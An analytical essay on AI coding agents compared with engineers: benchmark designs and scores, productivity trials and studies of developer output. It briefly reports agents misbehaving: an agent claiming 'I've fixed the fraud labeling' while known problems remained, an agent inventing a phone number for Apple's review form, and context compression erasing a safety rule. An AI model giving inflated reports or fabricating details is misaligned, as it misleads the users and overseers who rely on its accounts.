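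The data company Surge AI built a benchmark from open-ended requests in October 2026. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes its 60 tasks, all written by engineers at staff level or above. Staff engineers rank above senior engineers, and some large technology companies call the grade L7. Junior engineers usually get well-defined problems, while staff engineers are more likely to get vague ones and spend much of their job noticing what could go wrong.

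Thirty-eight of the tasks use private production code from three companies, and the other 22 use open-source projects. One of the private codebases, from a money-management app, has about 250,000 lines. The requests include "Make this faster" and "Migrate these API tokens to secure hashes". Most call for a new feature or a repair, but others call for a code review, a rollout plan or an explanation of why the obvious change would cause a bigger problem. Ten of the requests rest on a false premise. Nearly all the tasks are in Ruby, TypeScript, Python or JavaScript, which limits their variety.

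### Hidden criteria and the pass rule

An open-ended request has many good solutions, and a fixed set of unit tests would reject some of them. Each task therefore has a rubric, which the agent never sees. The 60 rubrics contain 1,287 criteria, with a median of 22 per task. Each criterion belongs to one or more of eight dimensions of engineering behaviour.

The task authors also rate how serious it would be to miss each criterion. A "crux" criterion is the point of the task, and missing a "critical" one makes the work unacceptable. Both kinds are gating criteria, which means an attempt fails if it misses any of them. The table shows how many of the 374 gating criteria, about six per task, fall under each dimension. Some fall under more than one.

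| Dimension | What it covers | Gating criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Whether the requested change works | 171 |
| Truthful reporting | Whether the agent gives an accurate account of its work and checks | 66 |
| Verification | Whether the agent tested its work, including unusual cases | 58 |
| Engineering craft | Whether the design is secure, maintainable and suited to the system | 53 |
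| Thought partnership | Whether the agent questioned wrong assumptions and raised unstated risks | 51 |
| Communication | Whether the agent explained its decisions and what remains to be done | 35 |
| Persistence | Whether the agent recovered from setbacks and sought clarification when necessary | 22 |
| Practical judgment | Whether the agent reused existing features and avoided needless complexity | 14 |

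Heiner and colleagues keep the real criteria secret but wrote one as an illustration. In it, a company fails to process some of the automatic messages it receives from its partners' systems. Those systems keep resending the failed messages, so a user asks the agent to reply "success" every time. If the agent does only that, the company loses those messages, because the systems will stop resending them. To meet the criterion, the agent must either preserve the messages, for example by storing them before it replies, or warn the user about the loss.

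OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol grades every attempt. It reads the agent's session record, inspects and runs the code, and marks each criterion as a pass, a partial pass or a fail. It is not shown which criteria are gating. For 44 of the tasks it also sees the results of automated checks, usually the project's own tests, but it uses these only as evidence. An attempt passes if it fully passes every gating criterion.

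More than half of the gating criteria (203 of 374) test something other than whether the requested change works. In 55 of the 60 tasks, an agent can write working code and still fail because it did not check an edge case, raise a risk or describe its work accurately.

### A hidden hazard and an unneeded feature

In one task, the user asks the agent to fix a typo in a variable for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and other infrastructure from written descriptions. The fix is trivial, but deploying it could make Terraform replace a load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic among servers. Terraform can't change some settings on an existing component, so it deletes and recreates the component, which may take a service offline. The agent gets credit for noticing this risk and warning the user before anyone deploys the fix.

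An agent can also do too much. A user of a charitable-giving app asked for a way to split a donation among several organisations, as long as the total matched the donor's pledge. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new interface and database structure, which passed 267 tests and another four in a browser. But the app could already split donations, and Opus had come across the code that did it. The company would now have two pieces of code for one feature, and anyone who fixed a bug in one would have to remember to check the other. A staff engineer would have pointed to the existing feature and asked what else the user needed.

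Heiner and colleagues consider two explanations for these failures. A single habit, accepting requests without examining them, may lead agents both to miss hazards and to build things nobody needs. Or there may be a trade-off, with more suspicious agents catching more hazards but also raising more needless objections. If so, agents that do better on hazards should do worse on tasks that penalise needless caution. Outsiders can't yet check this because the public leaderboard has no per-task results.

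An attempt can fail because of the agent's final report even when the work behind it is good. In another task, the agent had to make the fraud labels in a set of training data trustworthy. Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5 did, but it opened its report with "I've fixed the fraud labeling" when known problems remained, and it failed. Sonnet fixed one bug, added checks that would reveal the other problems, and explained which repairs would need the real data. In an office, a manager could have corrected the impression Opus gave with one follow-up question, but in sudo L7 the attempt ends with the agent's first report.

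### Scores on sudo L7

The leaderboard of 13 November 2026 covers 19 models, each with three attempts per task. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, Sonnet 5.5 passed 50.6% and Opus 5.5 passed 46.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol followed with 33.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 32.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 31.1%. No other model passed more than 18.9%.

The top three models are too close to rank. If every task were equally hard and a model's attempts were independent, the margin of error at a 50% pass rate would be ±7.3 points. If a model's three attempts at a task always had the same outcome, 180 attempts would give no more information than 60, and the margin would be ±12.7 points. Even then, Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Fable 5.1 would be too large to attribute to chance.

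Fable 5.1 scored similarly on another benchmark of private code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that the model came first with 38.8% on tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and migrating customers. The benchmark had only ten tasks, so the margin of error could be as wide as 30 points.

### Would staff engineers do better?

These scores don't show whether the agents are worse than staff engineers, because Heiner and colleagues report no attempts by engineers. The researchers used agents' attempts to check that the tasks were solvable.

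A staff engineer might also fall well short of 100%. With about six gating criteria per task, 52% is roughly what an agent would score if it met each one 90% of the time and failures were independent. On the same assumption, an engineer would have to meet each one about 98% of the time to pass 90% of the tasks.

The choice of tasks also lowers the agents' scores, because every task began with a leading model's failure. Suppose an agent and an engineer each fail 20 of 100 ordinary requests, each would fail the same 20 on every attempt, and the agent's failures are unrelated to the engineer's. A benchmark made from the agent's 20 failures would give the agent 0% and the engineer about 80%, though they are equally good at the job. The bias in sudo L7 is probably smaller, because models sometimes succeed at a task they failed before, and some of the tested models are newer than the tasks. According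 to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, a month after the benchmark. If Fable 5.1 was among the models whose failures inspired the tasks, some of Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over it comes from that selection. Either way, Fable 5.2 would probably fail far fewer than 48% of ordinary requests.

The agents were also handicapped by having nobody to consult. An agent could ask a question only in its final report, which ended the attempt. ezyang (2026) points out that a newly hired L7 engineer in charge of a big project would read code and documents, talk to people and do small starter tasks before starting to code the project. Under the rules of sudo L7, an engineer couldn't talk to anyone either. A maintainer of the charitable-giving app would probably know that it can already split donations, but an outsider with five hours to learn the codebase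 might miss this, as Opus did.

Giving agents colleagues doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark set in a simulated company where 26 colleagues hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that check whether a change works, but fully completed fewer than 8% of the 101 assignments. Having to satisfy every requirement would lower an engineer's completion rate too, so the 8% is hard to interpret without a human result.

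The grading is another reason for doubt. Heiner and colleagues had a software engineer and three models other than GPT-6 Sol judge the same 293 criteria. Each model agreed with the engineer on 85% or 86% of them, and a second engineer agreed with the first on 85%, so models seem to grade about as well as people. But the verdicts cover only five tasks, and both engineers saw the models' verdict whenever all three models agreed, which may have raised these percentages. The only evidence on GPT-6 Sol's own grading is an internal comparison, in which it did as well as the best graders.

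Engineers who disagree on 15% of single verdicts will often disagree about whether an attempt passes. If their disagreements were independent, they would give matching verdicts on all six gating criteria only 38% of the time. They may agree more often on gating criteria, which cover the most serious faults. Even so, a good engineer could fail a task by disagreeing with the task's author on one point.

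Surge AI sells training services and the work of human experts to AI developers, so it benefits from evidence that models lack expert judgement. This is a reason to be careful with the overall percentage, which depends on the tasks the company chose. It matters less for individual cases such as the duplicate donation system, which most engineers would consider a mistake. Surge AI has reported similar failures in other professions. In *DAYJOB* (2026), its benchmark of tax work, an agent correctly told a client that she could sell her home on either of two dates and keep a tax break, but did not mention the deadline after which she would lose it.

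I expect the maintainers of these codebases to beat the agents, because they already know most of what the requests leave out. I am much less certain that an equally skilled outsider would.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to test whether the maintainers of an open-source project would accept an agent's changes. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the original version, which has 150 tasks from 36 projects. Maintainers wrote the criteria for their own projects and marked some as blockers, meaning they would refuse any change that failed one. A change that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other change is scored by the weighted share of criteria it meets.

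The software runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, since a test that passes there would not have caught the bug. It can also limit which files an agent changes and how much it changes them. For complex tasks, a language model adapts the hidden tests to the agent's code, so that a good solution doesn't fail just because it uses a different function name.

In one C++ project, the agent had to write a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The rubric lists this as a blocker, so the whole change scored zero. A less strict maintainer might have merged it and fixed it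 later.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. It also has more projects and more blockers, and many of the blockers test thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads the launch results with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. Both had scored about ten points higher on version 1.1, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Cognition increased the scope, variety and number of requirements at once, so the drops don't show which change lowered scores most.

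Opus scored 45.5%, but maintainers might refuse fewer than 54.5% of its changes, because a change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for lesser faults. The share that clears every blocker must be at least 45.5%, and it would be about 54% if those changes earned 85% of the marks on average.

Agents can fail just as often when a request leaves little out. Cognition quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that specifies which features to build and which to omit, and requires the new code to run at least 5,000 times as fast as the old. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4 and 53.3% on FrontierCode 1.1. The two scores measure different things, but they show that a low score on open-ended work can come from the difficulty of the work as well as from what the request leaves out.

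Cognition is ranking its own model, SWE-2, against its competitors' models. It announced that SWE-2 had scored 50.0% on version 1.1, within a point of Claude Fable 5.1, and then published a score of 23.9% on version 2.0. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by about six points on both versions. This suggests that the benefits of the extra training weren't limited to the older tasks.

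FrontierCode has no proper human baseline either. Cognition's researchers solved a random subset of the original tasks to check that the instructions were clear and the grading was fair, but Lu and colleagues don't report their scores. A human baseline would take much less time than writing the tasks did. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours in total, while having engineers attempt every sudo L7 task once would take at most 300 hours.

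The benchmark's standard is also higher than the one maintainers apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers found edge cases that the merged code missed. So some of the human code in these projects would probably fail the benchmark.

### ExpertCrowd-SWE

The requests in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* are less open-ended. Engineers from the freelance network Toptal wrote its 100 tickets for 87 projects that they know but the agents don't. The median ticket is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. The engineers could leave out a project's conventions if an agent could discover them in the code, but they could not rely on facts missing from the repository, whereas a real manager's preferences are often unwritten.

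Agents earn partial credit. An attempt that meets criteria worth 90% of the marks still drops to a cap, such as 60%, if it misses a blocker. It scores zero if it breaks an absolute condition, for example by editing the project's own tests to make them pass.

| Benchmark and measure | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| sudo L7: attempts that meet every gating criterion | 46.1% | 31.1% |
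| FrontierCode 2.0: weighted score, zero if a blocker fails | 45.5% | 42.8% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE: score with partial credit | 67.3% | 63.7% |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE: runs with full marks | 26.6% | 23.4% |

One could therefore say of the same runs that Opus does two-thirds of the work or that it finishes about a quarter of the tickets. It lost only 3.7 points to blockers and absolute conditions. Most of the points it lost were on ordinary criteria, nearly all of them automated checks of what the code does, so incomplete or faulty behaviour was a bigger problem on these tickets than poor style.

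Some failures are hard to predict from average scores. On a ticket about cancelling tasks in Asynq, a library for scheduling background work, Opus scored zero in all five runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6% on the same ticket, though its overall score is less than half of Opus's.

The human reference solutions score 100% because Toptal accepts a ticket only if its writer's solution earns full marks. The ticket writers chose problems they had already solved, in code they knew, and Toptal then picked the final 100 tickets for being hard for current models. However, the researchers discarded and repeated runs that reached a limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus, which may have raised Opus's score. As with sudo L7, there is no result for engineers who were new to the code.

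### How often maintainers reject code that passes tests

METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests. This is still the most direct estimate, but the models it covers are no newer than late 2025. The newer benchmarks include maintainers' objections in their scores, but a single score doesn't show how many changes passed the tests and failed for another reason.

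The rate also depends on the quality of the tests. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results in February 2026, after it audited 138 of the problems and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, were broken. Weak tests pass bad changes, which maintainers then reject, while overly strict tests fail good changes before a maintainer sees them. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's grading accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro's. Maintainers would object to less in the changes that pass stricter tests, even if the agents had not improved.

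Maintainers also reject human work, including, in METR's study, changes that their projects had already merged. When people and agents submitted real proposals to speed up open-source projects, maintainers' acceptance rate was 19 percentage points higher for people. That gap is the closest thing here to a human baseline for maintainers' approval, and it is much smaller than the gap between 52% and a perfect score. But it covers only performance work, and the people and agents worked on different problems.

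## The output of working developers who use AI

A developer's job is broader than any benchmark and includes deciding what to build, reviewing colleagues' code, releasing new versions and keeping old systems running. Nobody has held a contest between AI systems and people across all of that work. The evidence instead shows how much AI tools change the output of developers who use them.

### METR's randomised trial

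The first careful trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on the trial, which METR ran with 16 developers between February and June 2025. They worked on their own projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had contributed to them for an average of five years.

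Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and recorded their own working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

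Because jobs were randomly assigned to allow AI or not, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. Listing the jobs beforehand also avoids a problem with counting lines of code or completed changes, since AI could raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting one job into two.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew well. They said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects.

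The models in this trial are long out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current tools. The developers' mistake still matters because much of the newer evidence relies on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

### Why METR could not repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more.

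The true gain is probably larger, because the developers and tasks AI would help most were often missing. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

A trial can miss a large time saving if developers withhold the jobs where AI helps most. For example, a hypothetical developer has ten jobs. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each without it and two hours with it. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the developer withholds the two long jobs, the measured saving is zero.

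Giving everyone the same job avoids this problem. In a small pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, or about 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures only the difference between the two models. The task is also narrow, with a goal that software can measure.

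Surveys cover more of the job but depend on people's judgement. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes low-value work quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building a data dashboard that would once have taken two days, but might never have thought it worth that much time.

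The same problem affects estimates based on records of AI use. METR (2026) had a language model judge how long the work in 5,305 coding sessions would have taken without AI. For seven METR staff, the estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. The paper treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. The reason, as Epoch AI explains in a similar analysis, is that without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different.

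### A company that tried to double its output

Company records don't rely on guesses about time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set a target for AI-assisted output. In June 2025, its technology chief announced that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main code.

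The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But some of that rise might have happened without AI, for example because the target put pressure on everyone.

To separate the two, the researchers used difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting to use AI, or 1.5 times as many. Over the same months, colleagues whose AI use did not change go from 20 to 24, or 1.2 times as many. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so the estimated gain from AI is 25%. This assumes that the developer's output would otherwise have grown at the same rate as the colleagues' output.

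The main estimate in the study by He and colleagues is that AI had raised output to 1.46 times its former level by April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with heavier use. The method leaves out any benefit that reached everyone at once, such as automated code reviewers. They therefore estimate that AI's total effect was to raise output to between about 1.5 and 2.09 times its former level.

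Even the lower figure is uncertain, because the developers chose when to start and how much to use AI. Any other change that raised a developer's output in the same month would make AI look more effective than it was. The researchers' preferred method gave an average gain of 22% over all the months of use. Two other methods, which compare each developer only with colleagues who had not yet started, gave 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

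The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting up their work, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Engineers in the lowest grade gained about 27%, senior engineers 42% and staff engineers 39%. The differences between grades could be chance, but AI did not help only beginners. The age of the code mattered more, with a gain of 44% in projects created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where the true gain could have been zero. That fits METR's first trial, in which the projects averaged about ten years old.

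The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise. This is some evidence that code quality did not decline, but the measure would miss gradual problems, such as code becoming harder to maintain. Bug fixes also increased faster than pull requests, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

People were also checking less. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Wang and colleagues point out in *Position* that tests are not independent evidence when the same AI writes both the tests and the code, so tests may not make up for the drop in human review.

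### From written code to released software

A pull request is only a step towards software that people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured the later steps for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. It covered autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone on an assigned job.

They matched each developer who adopted a tool with another who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier. A comparison with developers in the same year would have been less reliable, because many of them may have been using AI privately. Developers also often try new tools during busy periods, when their output would have been high anyway, so the match had to have submitted a pull request on the corresponding date.

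As a further check, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits (recorded sets of code changes). Commits rose 23% after developers started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, but 109% after they started using supervised AI agents, so busy periods can't explain most of the increase with agents.

The combined effect of all three kinds of AI tool shrinks at each step towards a release:

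| Measure | Output after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

These figures average each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. The percentage gains were smaller for prolific programmers. With supervised agents, commits rose by 62% in the most active quarter of developers and by 217% in the least active. The 180% rise in commits therefore overstates both the growth in total activity and the benefit to the developers most like top programmers.

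App stores show a similar pattern. About 100,000 new iPhone apps came out in April 2026, compared with 30,000 to 50,000 a month before coding agents became widespread. But Demirer and colleagues found no rise in the total use of new apps in the three months after release, measured by downloads on Android and Chrome and by ratings on iPhones. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time for more apps. The data leave out software that companies build for their own use.

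### How a bottleneck limits the gain

Suppose writing code takes 40% of a project's time, and planning, review, testing and release take the other 60%. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, coding takes only 4% of the project's original time. The other work still takes 60%, so the project takes 64% of its original time, making it about 1.6 times as fast.

If a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k). When s is 40%, the speed-up can't exceed 1.67, however large k is. Near that limit, an AI that was much better at writing code would make almost no difference unless it also sped up the other work.

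The gain can be smaller still if faster writing slows the other stages. If review took 20% of the project's time and now takes 50% longer, the project takes 74% of its former time and the speed-up drops to 1.35. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data from 718 companies and found that after companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

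Demirer and colleagues estimated how strongly such limits apply by fitting a model to the autocomplete results. In the model, if one stage produces A times as much and people put the same effort into the next stage, the next stage's output grows by a factor of (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3). Autocomplete increased lines of code 3.28-fold. The formula predicts a 1.54-fold increase in files changed, and the measured increase was 1.51-fold.

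Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of code could multiply the next stage's output by at most 1.59. Supervised agents alone exceeded that limit, multiplying the number of files changed by 2.87, probably because they do some of the later work as well as write code. The limit can therefore rise as AI takes over more stages.

Because AI makes code easier to produce, people may also build things they would not have built before. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In the 40% example, finished projects and their code could rise to only 1.67 times their previous level, so an eightfold increase would have to include extra code per project. Kwa (2026), a note by a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if each line is worth as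 much as before. Others at METR disagree with the note's assumptions and conclusion.

### People with AI and AI alone

None of these studies compares an AI working alone with a top engineer. People chose the projects and tools, and they usually supervised or reviewed the work. A team's output might double with AI if the AI did half of the work well and was incapable of the rest. It might also double if the AI could do everything but the team spent half its time checking it.

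METR's 19% slowdown also comes from comparing experts who could use AI with the same experts when they couldn't, so it doesn't show that the developers were better than the AI. The paper does mention early tests in which an agent worked alone on some of the same projects. The agent could often write the core of a change but didn't meet requirements for documentation, tests or style, and maintainers may reject working code for such faults.

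The small rise in releases suggests that the AI tools available in 2025 had not removed the limits on producing finished software, but those limits may have come from company rules or a shortage of reviewers as much as from what the AI could do. Newer agents might do more of the job. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of early Claude Code users rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The study by He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after that release or the next, though few of the company's developers still worked without AI by then.

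Counts of output also leave out some of a top engineer's most valuable work. In the donation-splitting task, pointing to the existing feature would have been better than the large working change that Claude Opus 5.5 made, but it would not have counted as a pull request.

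## Why the AI lead shrinks in some kinds of broad work and not in others

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line program almost perfectly, yet the newer Claude Opus 5.5 failed a request to split donations, for which the best response was to write no code. How well an AI system does therefore can't depend only on the amount of code. The table compares eight kinds of programming work. "Feedback" is what the agent can learn about the quality of its work before it finishes.

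| Work | Scope | Variety | Openness | Feedback during the work | Human standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder finals | One short program | Low | None | Own tests and the judge's verdict or score | Twelve finalists, same time limit | AI ahead |
| IOI and ICPC | One short program | Low | None | Own tests, usually with the judge's verdict or score | Top students, same time limit | AI ahead |
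| Specialist tasks | One routine or program | High | Low | Usually a score or timings | Mostly existing expert code | AI usually ahead |
| FrontierCS 2 | One component | 13 fields | Low | A score for every patch | Published research code | Best agent about even |
| FrontierRefactor | 18 to 48,000 lines | Seven languages | Low | The agent's own timings | None under the same conditions | No steady fall with size |
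| Rebuilding programs | A whole program | Many kinds of program | Almost none | The original program, sometimes with tests | Estimated working time | AI faster and cheaper on some programs |
| sudo L7 | Part of a production system | Mostly four languages | High | Own tests, with nobody to ask | None | Best agent passes about half |
| Developers' jobs | A whole job | High | High | Colleagues and users | Developers without AI | Output usually rises, with no test of AI alone |

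Only the contests and a few of the specialist tests have results from people who worked under similar conditions. Scope, openness and feedback tend to change together from row to row, so the table alone can't show which of them reduces the AI lead.

### Errors that compound as the work grows

A larger job takes more steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) argues that even a small error rate per step can make an agent that is reliable on short tasks fail nearly always on long ones. If errors are independent and an agent gets 99% of steps right, its chance of a perfect run falls to one half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes 693 steps.

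Small improvements on single steps can therefore make much longer tasks possible, which is the main point of *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). In its experiments, models received a plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Accuracy still fell as the tasks got longer, partly because a model that had already made mistakes was more likely to make new ones.

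An agent can also lose its instructions in a long session, because it often compresses older text to make room in its context window. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes how this compression can erase a safety rule given at the start of a task, because the rule looks irrelevant until the agent is about to break it.

All six models that Wang and colleagues tested in FrontierRefactor did better on whole repositories than on short routines, with Claude Opus 5 rising from 22.2% to 51.9%. If compounding errors were the main problem, success should have fallen steadily as the code got larger. The repository results all come from the same nine repositories, which may have been easy to speed up. But GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each preserved the program's behaviour in all 27 of their repository runs, even though the median repository had more than 14,000 lines.

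Rebuilt programs are stronger evidence against size as the main cause. To have an even chance of writing 16,000 correct lines without making any corrections, an agent could get only about one line in 23,000 wrong. It is much more likely that agents make many mistakes and repair them. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 1% of steps, but its tests catch 99% of the errors and it fixes those. Only one step in 10,000 then leaves a lasting error, so the agent has an even chance of completing about 6,900 steps without one, compared with 69 if it fixed nothing.

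Agents still have more trouble rebuilding large systems such as FFmpeg than small utilities. But errors compound in people's work too, so compounding reduces the AI lead only if an agent's uncorrected errors build up faster than an engineer's.

### Whether the agent can check its own work

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, written in early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that agents can now complete enormous software engineering (SWE) tasks if checking the result is easy and takes few resources. He explains that the agent writes a set of tests and then spends a long time using them to improve its program. A bad decision rarely ruins the project, because a later test exposes it.

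Greenblatt estimated that the best public models of March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on such tasks when the tasks required no new ideas. This was about 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, though he had expected only about four times. He thought their horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

Some of Greenblatt's evidence comes from his own trials. He spent an hour or two writing guidance for agents on two projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In some respects, one of the resulting programs came close to or even beat a commercial-scale closed-source product, but it had bugs and missing features. The code quality was low, and he sometimes had to tell the agents to keep going. He doesn't name the projects, so others can't check how good the programs were.

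Claude Opus 4.7 did much better on MirrorCode, where it could see some of the tests, than on ProgramBench, where it could see none. That fits his argument, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

FrontierCS 2 shows that a score is not enough for an agent to succeed, since every agent that Mang and colleagues tested failed the same 16 tasks. A score can show an agent whether an idea worked, but the agent still has to think of the idea. Greenblatt found the same limit when he asked agents to improve AI research code that was already well optimised. They made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week, and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

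Agents also don't always use the checks they have. In FrontierRefactor, they could time their code at any time, but they ran a timing command in only 58.1% of runs and a profiler in 7.1%.

Written criticism seems harder for agents to use than a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by CRUX, a project led from Princeton University that studies AI agents on long, realistic tasks. CRUX gave the research question from each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

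The agents did all the engineering without help, but human reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had already received dozens of AI-written reviews of their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the problems the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments. They also stopped with more than half of the model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness produced nearly all the same failures.

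### What the request leaves out

An agent can't test for a requirement it doesn't know about. In *Position*, Wang and colleagues argue that agents' failures increasingly come from misunderstanding what the user wants rather than from writing code that doesn't run. They describe a "clarification spiral", in which an agent starts coding on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and explains more, and the next version contains a new misunderstanding.

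This would explain why a small, open-ended request can be harder than a large, complete specification. A quarter of the criteria in sudo L7 are about avoiding plausible mistakes that a user would seldom think to mention, such as breaking a neighbouring feature.

Missing knowledge and poor judgement can both cause such failures, and they need different remedies. The developers in METR's first trial said that AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects, which better documentation could supply. But Claude Opus 5.5 built a second version of the code for splitting donations after coming across the existing one. Heiner and colleagues infer that it either misunderstood the existing code or failed to question the request, so more documentation might not have helped.

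Messy surroundings alone don't make agents fail. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the CRUX team asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it lost track of where some login details were. The run cost about $1,000. Developing the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had finished its review.

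That job involved many different real-world steps, but Apple's forms and instructions specified much of what the agent had to do, and Apple's decision showed whether it had succeeded. Apple approved the app even though the agent had invented a phone number for the review form, so approval didn't mean that the agent had behaved acceptably at every step.

Unstated requirements can't explain every low score, since GPT-6 Astra does only slightly better with the detailed instructions of Terminal-Bench 4 than on FrontierCode.

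### What developers can train for

AI companies can often train models on the same tasks where agents can check their own work. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for a developer to optimise a model on. The AI lead may therefore be largest where models have had the most training. If so, it should shrink on work that software can't score, even when the job is small.

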